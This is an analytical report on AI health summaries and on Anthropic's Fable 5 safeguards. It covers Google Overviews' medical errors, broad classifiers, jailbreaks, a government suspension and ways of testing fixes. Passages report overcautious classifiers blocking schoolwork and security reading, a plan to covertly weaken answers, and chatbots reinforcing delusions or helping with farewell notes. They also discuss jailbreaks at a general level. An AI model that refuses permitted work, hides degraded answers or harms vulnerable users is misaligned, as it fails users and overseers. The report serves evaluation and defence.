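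The same defence doesn't work for the pancreatic-cancer answer. A high-quality page might well recommend a low-fat diet to the general public, but that advice would still be dangerous for people with pancreatic cancer. Tessa's calorie advice was likewise ordinary guidance given to people it could harm.

The charities have a reason to look for mistakes in Overviews, because Overviews keep visitors away from their websites. Half of the organisations at the 2025 meeting reported a fall in traffic, and about a tenth reported fewer calls to their helplines. In a later survey by the Patient Information Forum, 49 per cent of members had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in Overviews. The survey doesn't give an error rate, but the faults the charities described are specific enough for any doctor to check.

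Rijo reports that website owners have been able to withdraw their sites from Overviews and AI Mode since summer 2026, through a setting Google introduced under pressure from Britain's competition regulator. The setting is close to useless as a safety measure for a health charity. If the British Liver Trust withdrew its pages, Google could still summarise liver tests, but with one fewer good source.

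### What the audits found

In March 2025, Google wrote that for many sensitive subjects, Overviews would inform people when it was important to seek expert advice. Hu and colleagues ran their test a month later and found a suggestion to consult a professional in only 11 per cent of Overviews and 7 per cent of featured snippets. Many of the questions, such as how long baby acne lasts, probably didn't need such advice. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for when an answer should include a warning. They also didn't have doctors judge whether the answers were correct.

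Agnoli and colleagues came closer to that in September 2026. They used questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians. An answer might gain points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viruses, or lose points for recommending a double dose of a blood thinner. The researchers sent the questions to Google over three days, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model graded the Overviews. On a sample of 3,000 gradings, the model agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other.

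The Overviews earned 38.2 per cent of the available points, with 54.2 per cent for accuracy and 21.6 per cent for completeness. These percentages are shares of points, not of correct answers. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, and an Overview of about 280 words can't include everything a doctor might want to mention.

The result for harmful content is more worrying. For 2,065 of the Overviews, physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that the answer should avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. In 22.2 per cent of these cases, the Overview made at least one of those claims. A general check for factual errors found nothing wrong with 93.4 per cent of the Overviews it covered, yet 28 per cent of those that passed contained a claim physicians had warned against. If Google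 relies on a similar check when it says the "vast majority" of Overviews are accurate, it could be missing many such claims.

After correcting for the checking software's mistakes, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7 per cent of the statements that cited them (95 per cent confidence interval 45.3 to 68.6). When a parent asked about a child's bump on the head, for instance, the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its sources recommended. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes another audit, which found that about one in nine claims in Overviews lacked support. Studies of other subjects have used simpler questions and different checking methods, so the gap doesn't prove that Google handles health worse.

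Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported an Overview and how well it scored on the physicians' criteria. Overviews without links scored about the same as the rest. The model may write mostly from what it learned in training and add the links afterwards, though the study can't show this. If so, cleaning up the sources, which was half of Google's response in 2024, would do less for ordinary medical questions than it did for the question about eating rocks.

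Between May and July 2026, Common Sense Media tested whether the features detect when a young person is in trouble, using accounts registered to children aged 11 and 15. In 214 searches that clearly called for a hotline or medical referral, Overviews supplied one 58 per cent of the time and AI Mode 77 per cent. For searches about disordered eating, the figures were 38 and 65 per cent.

Google's blocks on named subjects left gaps. BrightEdge had found no Overviews for the words "anorexia" and "bulimia", but a teenager with an eating disorder may never type either. When one tester wrote "I feel better after I vomit", the Overview replied that this was completely normal. Both features sometimes recommended the National Eating Disorders Association's helpline, which had closed in 2023. Google told Common Sense Media that it had since made changes for some of the prompts.

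### A health feature that Google did withdraw

In March 2025, as it expanded health Overviews, Google launched "What People Suggest" on mobile phones in the United States. The feature used AI to sort online discussions into themes, so that someone with arthritis could see how others with the condition exercised. It drew on sites such as Reddit, Quora and X, according to TechSpot. The launch was surprising because Google had promised less than a year earlier to limit forum content in answers that could mislead.

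Google confirmed a year later that it had removed the feature, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes ‘What People Suggest,’ Expands Health AI Tools* and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Removes "What People Suggest" Health SERP Feature* (March 2026). It said the decision was unrelated to safety or quality. That may be true, since Google often drops products and announced new AI tools for health videos on YouTube around the same time. Either way, the removal isn't evidence that Google had become more cautious about health. Users can still find the discussions by adding "Reddit" to a search.

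### Would turning off health Overviews have helped?

In 2025, the charities asked Google to suspend all health Overviews in Britain until it had resolved the problems. The benefit to users would have depended on what replaced the Overviews, which for most searches is a list of web pages, perhaps with a featured snippet on top.

Agnoli and colleagues compared each Overview's sources with the top five ordinary search results for the same question. The ordinary results included more government and academic health sites and scored higher on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page names a qualified author. But the differences were small, at most 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers didn't grade the ordinary results against the physicians' criteria, so nobody knows how often those pages contain the same harmful claims.

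A featured snippet could easily have repeated the original liver fault, because it shows one excerpt from one page, and for a question about normal ranges that excerpt will often be a row of numbers. In the baby-care audit, snippets carried even fewer warnings than Overviews and linked to commercial sites more often. But a reader can at least see that a snippet's numbers come from a single website.

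How much the summaries mislead people also depends on whether they read further. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people click on fewer links when an Overview appears and rarely check it against its sources. In a 2025 interview study, *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, no participant reported stopping at the Overview. Five said they skipped it, one of them because this was the AI that had told people to eat "three rocks per day". People are probably more careful than usual when describing their search to a researcher, so the research that Agnoli and colleagues cite is likely closer to everyday behaviour.

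A temporary suspension in Britain would have been a good idea. British users would have lost very little, since the NHS publishes free, plain-language pages on most conditions. Google could have used the time to make its system prefer British sources for British users, which, unlike removing two phrases, would have addressed a cause of the liver fault.

A permanent shutoff is harder to justify. In Agnoli and colleagues' test, Overviews scored 76.7 per cent on accuracy and completeness for the simplest questions, 28.8 per cent for those of medium complexity and 35.7 per cent for the most complex. Grading was easier for the simple questions, so the true gap may be smaller. In emergencies, 94.9 per cent of Overviews told people to seek care with the right urgency. Someone with chest pain is probably better off reading that advice at the top of the page than choosing among ten links. Menczer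 also mentions people who struggle with medical language or reading. A plain summary may be the only part of the page they can use.

Agnoli and colleagues recommend that Google disable Overviews for questions that are too complex or too risky. Their results support using complexity as a criterion. Risk is a worse criterion, because the riskiest questions got the highest scores, mostly because the emergency questions scored well. But a rule based only on complexity would have missed the liver searches, which were short and looked simple.

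Google would have done better to block whole types of question. It could have stopped summarising normal ranges for all medical tests, however people phrased the search, and told them to use the range printed on their own lab report. It could also have withheld diet advice for people with a named serious illness until specialists had checked it. People could still have read a summary about removing a splinter. Google would also have had to apply the blocks in AI Mode, where people could otherwise ask the same question with one more click.

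## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: biology blocked, then partly reopened

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began sending almost every biology question to a weaker model. It narrowed that block in August. Between those dates, a government order about the model's cybersecurity safeguards made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for 19 days. The biology block was a precaution, like Google's restriction on election questions, but Anthropic explained its reasons in more detail than Google did and published some figures.

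### Why Anthropic blocked biology

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted organisations could use, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice, according to Anthropic's launch announcement.

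Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it no longer relied on such narrow blocking because it worried that well-resourced groups would try to use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

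A filter can't easily separate dangerous biology work from legitimate research because the requests may look identical. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists produce by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Sophisticated attackers can exploit this by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

Anthropic could have delayed Fable 5 until it had a more precise classifier, which it thought would take weeks or months. It launched without biology so that people in other fields could start using the model. This seems reasonable, since biologists could still use Opus 4.8 and lost nothing they already had. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hurry. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable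 5* (Goldman, 2026).

O'Brien, Ee and Williams had advised developers to prepare their controls before release. Anthropic had a narrow biology filter from its earlier models and a very broad one for Fable 5, but apparently had no reliable filter in between.

### The safety margin

If a classifier blocked only clearly dangerous requests, every small misjudgement would let something harmful through. Anthropic therefore also blocks a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, it made this margin much larger than at any previous launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The biology classifier also had a very wide margin.

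The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier unlocks only requests inside the margin, most of which are harmless. Getting answers to dangerous requests takes a much better jailbreak.

There are good reasons for a wide margin in biology. Even a very rare success by an attacker could do enormous harm, and a student whose question is blocked still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. Reports in July 2026 of dangerous biological answers from ChatGPT describe the opposite error, blocking too little. But a margin is only useful near the dangerous requests, and blocking a question about natural selection adds almost no protection because the topic is so far from weapons research.

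### What people found blocked

In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Claburn (2026) collected some of the first complaints. Immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that nearly every session switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn, including one where he had typed only "hello!"

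Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* contains a possible explanation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory and any connected files, so a disease modeller's account might trigger them before the modeller has asked anything. In the passage Claburn quotes, Famulare rules out files and code but doesn't mention memory.

The block affected members of the public too. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a test in which basic questions about cancer triggered a switch to the weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" also triggered the switch the day after the launch, but soon got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter by then.

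The most systematic test is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. One blocked question was about giraffes and natural selection. The safeguards blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

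The test shows fairly clearly that the classifier blocked school and college coursework along with more advanced material. At the rates measured, a biology student couldn't have used Fable 5 for revision. The test's write-up stresses that the classifier was stricter on school biology than on virology, but with only 15 questions per subject, the difference between 15 blocked and 11 blocked could be chance.

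Security researchers had similar complaints. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM wrote that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it was remotely related to security (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). Matt Suiche, who works at a security start-up, found that a request for secure code was enough to trigger a downgrade, and suspected that the filter reacted to keywords. But none of the 15 exam questions on computer security triggered it, which suggests that it did more than match keywords. It may have reacted more to practical tasks than to textbook knowledge. Suiche still thought it better to start too strict and relax the limits later.

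### Under 5 per cent of sessions

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure includes justified blocks as well as mistaken ones, and it is a share of all sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with biology or security. SecurityBrief UK quoted a practitioner who mistook it for the false-positive rate and had seen far more legitimate security prompts blocked in testing.

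Suppose 3 per cent of sessions involve biology (an invented number) and the classifier fires in every one. The overall rate would be 3 per cent, comfortably below Anthropic's figure, yet biologists could never use Fable 5 for their work.

Outside testers got very different rates depending on what they asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and the team that runs Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based tasks.

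| Who counted | What they counted | Share blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All sessions | Under 5 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks from ten general tests | About 8 per cent |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long computer-based tasks | About 35 per cent |
| *False-Positive Measurement* | 60 exam questions in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology | 72 per cent |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100 per cent |

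The Vals AI results also suggest that users lost very little on short questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. On a set of short, graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent with this fallback, the second-best score Vals AI had recorded, and 55.56 per cent when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. The safeguards must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions.

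They probably lost more on longer work. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone, compared with a pass rate of 17.6 per cent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the fallback may explain only part of the gap.

Software that called Fable 5 directly received a refusal unless its developer had set up a fallback to another model. In the exam-question test, which ran through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, each blocked question produced an error message, and a single such error can stop a long automated job.

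After a block in Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The original request may then set off the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. A false positive in the middle of a long conversation can therefore affect many later answers.

### The limits that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction on requests about developing the most advanced AI models. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers without telling the user. It had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about safety tests, and expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected so strongly that Anthropic promised within about a day to make these interventions visible. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

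The restriction affected very few requests, but because it was hidden, every user had reason to worry about it. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the problem was hard for the model or Anthropic had weakened the response. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question or use another model. The change to visible blocks was therefore worthwhile, even if it made the restriction easier for competitors to detect.

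### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reported a gap in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

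The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Character.AI faced a similar problem with age, but it could estimate users' ages from their behaviour and accept some mistakes. An export order presumably allows far fewer mistakes.

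Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online, and few people could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days. Businesses were more exposed, particularly those whose software switched to the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check every tool that might call the suspended models, directly or indirectly.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model over one narrow gap, arguing that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI companies. It later reported that much weaker models, including some from competitors, could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. If so, the suspension gave little protection against the reported technique, because those models remained available.

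That is the company's assessment of its own product, and the government didn't explain its concern in detail in its letter. Officials may have been more worried about gaps that nobody had found yet. Before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. But an order that applied only to foreigners was an odd remedy, since any American attacker could have carried on.

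The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong.

The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the Amazon report. A classifier trained on a known example should catch it at a high rate, so the figure gives little idea of how the safeguards would handle a different approach. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but didn't estimate the increase. Those extra flags could easily have mattered more to programmers than the gap itself.

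Anthropic had good reason to accept a somewhat overcautious classifier, which was a small drawback compared with keeping the model offline. DW described the order as a potentially major setback for the company's plans to go public, and Anthropic lost customers to competitors every day the model was unavailable.

### A scale for judging severity

The episode prompted Anthropic to propose a common way of rating jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

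- Capability gain: how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including weaker models.
- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily other people can find or obtain it.

The first two describe what the attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a problem in practice. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promised to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

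By Anthropic's account, the June gap would score low on capability gain and breadth. A shared scale might have helped the company and the government agree to repair the gap while Fable 5 kept running. The scale wouldn't settle every dispute, because the two sides could still disagree about the scores, and the June proposal didn't explain how to combine them. For example, a trick that everybody knows and anyone can use, but that reveals nothing dangerous, would score high on two of the four criteria, so an average would make it look moderately serious even though it would do almost no harm.

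The scale also doesn't measure how many harmless requests a fix would block. Fixing one jailbreak may block a few strange prompts, while fixing another of equal severity blocks a good deal of ordinary programming. Unless companies estimate this loss alongside the severity score, they will tend to overreact to whichever jailbreak gets the most attention.

### Rewriting the biology classifier

The biology block remained after Fable 5 came back. It had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*, and some users reported that harmless sessions stopped mid-task. On 6 August Anthropic released a new version of the classifier in its own apps and on its developer platform, with other companies' cloud services to follow. By then people had used Fable 5 with the broad block for about 40 days.

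Anthropic first revised what it calls the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate permitted from blocked content. It described harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research with both good and bad uses.

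In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. The company expected people to notice the difference mainly when they asked about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and it expected doctors to get more help with clinical tasks. Blocked biology requests now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one that had handled them at launch.

Anthropic has described the 85 per cent fall in two ways. Its August announcement applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is accurate, fallbacks across all biology requests probably fell by less, because professional research stayed blocked.

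Neither version gives the number of missed harmful requests before and after the change. A company can cut false positives by making a classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it more lenient. Anthropic's careful rewriting suggests that the classifier did improve, but its announcement also describes moving the boundary so that more requests get through. Without the miss rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85 per cent came from better classification and how much from accepting more risk.

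Anthropic made a similar omission in June, when it published a figure for the cybersecurity repair's success but none for the harmless requests the repair blocked. For biology, it published the reduction in blocks without saying whether protection had changed. Publishing examples of missed requests would be unwise, since attackers could learn from them, but an overall rate would tell them very little.

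Fable 5 still didn't answer many questions about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Anthropic advised against using it for professional biology research or drug development. The company also kept a safety margin, though a smaller one, so some harmless questions outside those subjects would still trigger the classifier.

Users could have to pay for requests that are wrongly blocked. Where Anthropic bills by usage, it charges for requests that the biology classifier stops before the model has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. As of September 2026, Anthropic says biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, though it doesn't give those rates. The charge is probably small for someone with one question, but a laboratory that runs thousands of automated requests might notice it.

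In September, Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that allowed the new model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. The figure therefore overstates how much better the classifier had become at recognising harmless requests.

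### Access for verified professionals

Rewriting the rules helped students and patients, whose questions differ from those of someone trying to make a weapon. It did much less for professional researchers. Their requests may look just like an attacker's, so it is more useful to check who is asking.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it promised some biomedical researchers access without the biology safeguards "in the coming weeks", but this took longer than planned. According to Anthropic, biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to the weaker Opus models in August, although the first participants had joined an access programme that the company was setting up with the US government.

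The Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals a Mythos model with safeguards designed for research, while all other safeguards stay in place. In September, the program had only its first participants. By November, life scientists could apply for the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Verifying users is a better solution than loosening the filter for everyone, but it will still exclude some people with good reasons to ask. An established drug company can document its work far more easily than a student or a small laboratory. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only American organisations had access, so a vaccine researcher elsewhere still had to use a weaker model. Vetting also can't rule out a stolen account or a dishonest employee, which is a reason to keep some monitoring even for approved users.

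The November results suggest that the remaining safeguards have little effect on performance in many other kinds of scientific work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. It didn't publish a Fable score for protein design, where the restrictions presumably matter much more.

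In the same protein-design test, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Sending dangerous requests to a weaker model protects people only as long as that model remains weaker. If Anthropic makes Opus 5.5 the fallback for biology, most of the protection will have to come from that model's own safeguards.

### The pause in November

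On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

In June, Anthropic had rejected this option for Fable 5, releasing the model with crude filters and refining them while people used it. Most users got a better model sooner, but the filters wrongly blocked many requests in biology and security. Under the new policy, everyone has to wait for the next model, including people who would never have triggered a filter. They can keep using the models they already have, so the wait hurts them less than the June suspension did.

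## Testing whether a fix holds and what a block costs

Anthropic's 85 per cent drop in biology fallbacks is hard to judge because the company didn't publish how many harmful requests its new classifier missed. Any company can eliminate false positives by switching its classifier off, and it can stop a failure from recurring by blocking the whole subject. Testers need to measure both recurrence and overblocking on the same version of the product to judge a fix.

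### Looking for the same failure

Testers should start with the exact request that failed, because companies sometimes don't fix even that. In 2025 researchers warned OpenAI in a Stanford paper that ChatGPT gave information about tall bridges to people who seemed suicidal. Futurism found that it still did so nearly two months later, a day after OpenAI had promised better guardrails.

Passing that test proves little, since the engineers had the request in front of them while they worked. Rewordings they have never seen are a more useful test. Testers could write 600 versions of the question, give half to the engineers and withhold the rest until the repair is finished. Some versions should contain misspellings and abbreviations, like the "lft reference range" search that got past Google's liver-test block.

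Somebody outside the repair team should write the hidden half of the test questions, because people who know how a filter works tend to think of questions it can handle. Once the engineers see which hidden questions failed, they can fix those failures too, so the testers need new questions.

Copilot's election block stopped only 23 per cent of the European election questions asked in Greek, but it would have looked effective in an English-only test. Testers should also ask the same questions through every route to the model, including apps, websites and the API that other companies use.

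Some failures appear only when the user persists. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests for this with a simulated user who mentions suicidal thoughts in one of 15 opening messages developed by clinicians. When the chatbot suggests getting help elsewhere, the user declines and asks to keep talking. This repeats until a reply no longer contains a referral or the user has declined ten times. The researchers ran each opening ten times with each chatbot because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

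A test result applies only to the version tested. After each model update, testers should repeat the same set of questions to check whether the product has got worse, and add a set of new ones. If the answers improve on the repeated questions but not on the new ones, the engineers have probably corrected the model's answers to those particular questions without repairing the underlying fault.

### How much a clean test proves

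If a chatbot passes all *n* random, independent tests on some kind of question, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate on such questions is below about 3/*n*. This is because a chatbot with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing every test, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 bad answers in a million questions. With one failure in 300 tests, it could be as high as about 1.6 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible only if software asks the questions and grades most of the answers.

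The rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of what users ask, which they rarely are. The study of declined referrals had 150 conversations per chatbot, so a perfect score would suggest a failure rate below 2 per cent. But those conversations began with only 15 different messages. For other wordings, the effective sample size is closer to 15, and even with a perfect score the chatbot could still fail on nearly a fifth of them.

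Repeating the whole set of tests until the chatbot passes also defeats the purpose of testing. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests in a set. If the company makes repairs that don't change that rate and runs a new set after each one, the chatbot has roughly an even chance of passing at least one of the first 14 sets. The company should publish the failed rounds along with the successful one.

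### Simulated users in crisis

The largest recent test of this kind comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were designed to be difficult cases. Transluce used automated judges to check the conversations for 14 behaviours it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

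The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. They reinforced delusions and mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The models did worse when a user presented the crisis as a writing task. They would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user. In the few remaining cases where a model helped someone prepare for death, it often helped with a farewell note. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026).

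Axios also reports that models increasingly give users the harmful content they ask for while urging them, in the same reply, to seek support. A tester who only checks for a mention of a helpline would count such a reply as a success.

Other tests also show that models respond better to direct signs of danger than to indirect ones. The firm Mpathic tested models in 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases, and did worse on eating disorders, where users may describe symptoms as dieting or discipline. In another study, Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) found that all the models handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly.

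This gap is hard to close with a filter that checks only the latest message. A request for a sad story may be harmless on its own but alarming after an hour of talk about wanting to die. Blocking all fiction about suicide would also stop novelists and students. The test therefore has to include the earlier conversation, and some of the simulated users should be ordinary writers whom the model should help.

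Transluce deliberately chose difficult users to simulate, so its percentages don't measure how often real users get bad answers. It made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use the two companies' chatbots. With about 650 conversations per variant, or roughly four per simulated user, the test can reveal large differences between models but could easily miss a rare failure.

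Transluce also compared consumer apps with the APIs that most outside testers use. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps weren't generally safer, so API tests are a reasonable guide to how chatbots treat people in crisis. They aren't a reliable guide on every subject. For example, Gemini's app refused election questions that Google's API answered, often wrongly.

### Correcting a fact in the weights

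A company can try to change a specific fact in the model itself instead of filtering its answers. Researchers call this model editing or knowledge editing. The goal is to alter a few of the model's weights so that it gives the right answer from then on, without having to retrain it.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give an example. The edit is meant to teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. Researchers then measure three things:

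- Efficacy, also called reliability: does the model answer the original question correctly?
- Generalisation: does it also answer a paraphrase, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- Locality, also called specificity: does it still give the same answers to questions that the edit shouldn't affect, such as when a London clock tower was built?

*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) describes a common way to score knowledge edits. An edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new fact than to the old one. The paraphrase score uses the same test with a reworded prompt, and the neighbourhood score is the share of nearby facts that remain unchanged. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one weak result lowers it sharply. An editor that scores 95, 95 and 20 gets about 42, compared with 70 under an ordinary average.

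A question about a London clock tower is an easy test of locality for an edit about Grete Stern because the two are unrelated. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that even one edit can badly damage other answers when the edited subject appears in the text. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for instance, testers should check what the model writes about other landmarks in a passage that also mentions the Eiffel Tower.

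Earlier papers had reported success rates of around 96 per cent for model editing. Yang and colleagues used six editing methods to correct a small Llama model's wrong answers, then let the model answer normally. The average success rate was 38.5 per cent, ranging from 1.2 per cent for the worst method to 61.1 per cent for the best.

Much of the difference came from a shortcut called teacher forcing. When the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", the tester supplies "Horacio" and checks whether the model continues with "Coppola", even if the model would have started with another name. Testers also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, so they never saw what the model wrote next. Two of the newer methods did especially badly in the realistic test, mainly because their models gave the right answer and then added false information, which a chatbot user would also have read.

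Average success fell as edits accumulated, to about 10 per cent after 1,000 edits in a row. A company that tried to correct medical facts this way would soon reach 1,000 edits.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested three more recent editors on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their results show the effect of the shortcut, and a further loss on paraphrases:

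| Editor | Original question, with teacher forcing | Original question, answered normally | Paraphrase, answered normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 per cent | 18.1 per cent | 16.3 per cent |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 per cent | 78.0 per cent | 67.8 per cent |
| RLEdit | 93.6 per cent | 72.5 per cent | 64.8 per cent |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 per cent | 58.5 per cent | 49.2 per cent |

Gu and colleagues then made the edited models choose between the old answer and the new one. In one example, a model wrote the corrected answer, "DC Universe", when answering freely, but went back to "New Gods" when given both options. They call this surface compliance. It matters for a deployed chatbot because users often mention the wrong answer, perhaps by asking whether something they read is true. Repeated edits to the same fact also left traces that made later changes harder to undo.

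Later work suggests some progress. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) found that existing methods still deteriorate substantially as edits build up, but that its own method deteriorated less. In October, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still described generalisation as "far from satisfactory", but attributed part of the problem to how researchers set up and test edits.

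Yang and Gu's experiments used small, open models and tested single facts. Flattery isn't a single fact, so we can learn little from these measures about whether more training would stop it. For facts such as polling hours, giving the model a checked source is probably a better fix than editing its weights, because staff can update the source whenever needed.

### Harmless questions that look dangerous

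To measure overblocking, researchers first wrote harmless questions that a crude filter would reject. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2023), has 250 of them, such as how to kill a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe questions, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless questions. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2024), used language models to produce about 80,000 harmless prompts of this kind, and found that models that rejected more harmful requests generally rejected more harmless ones too.

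These benchmarks are good at finding filters that react to alarming words, but they can miss other kinds of overblocking. Fable 5's safeguards blocked a school question about giraffes and natural selection, which doesn't look dangerous. Testers should therefore include many ordinary questions from the subject the company is filtering.

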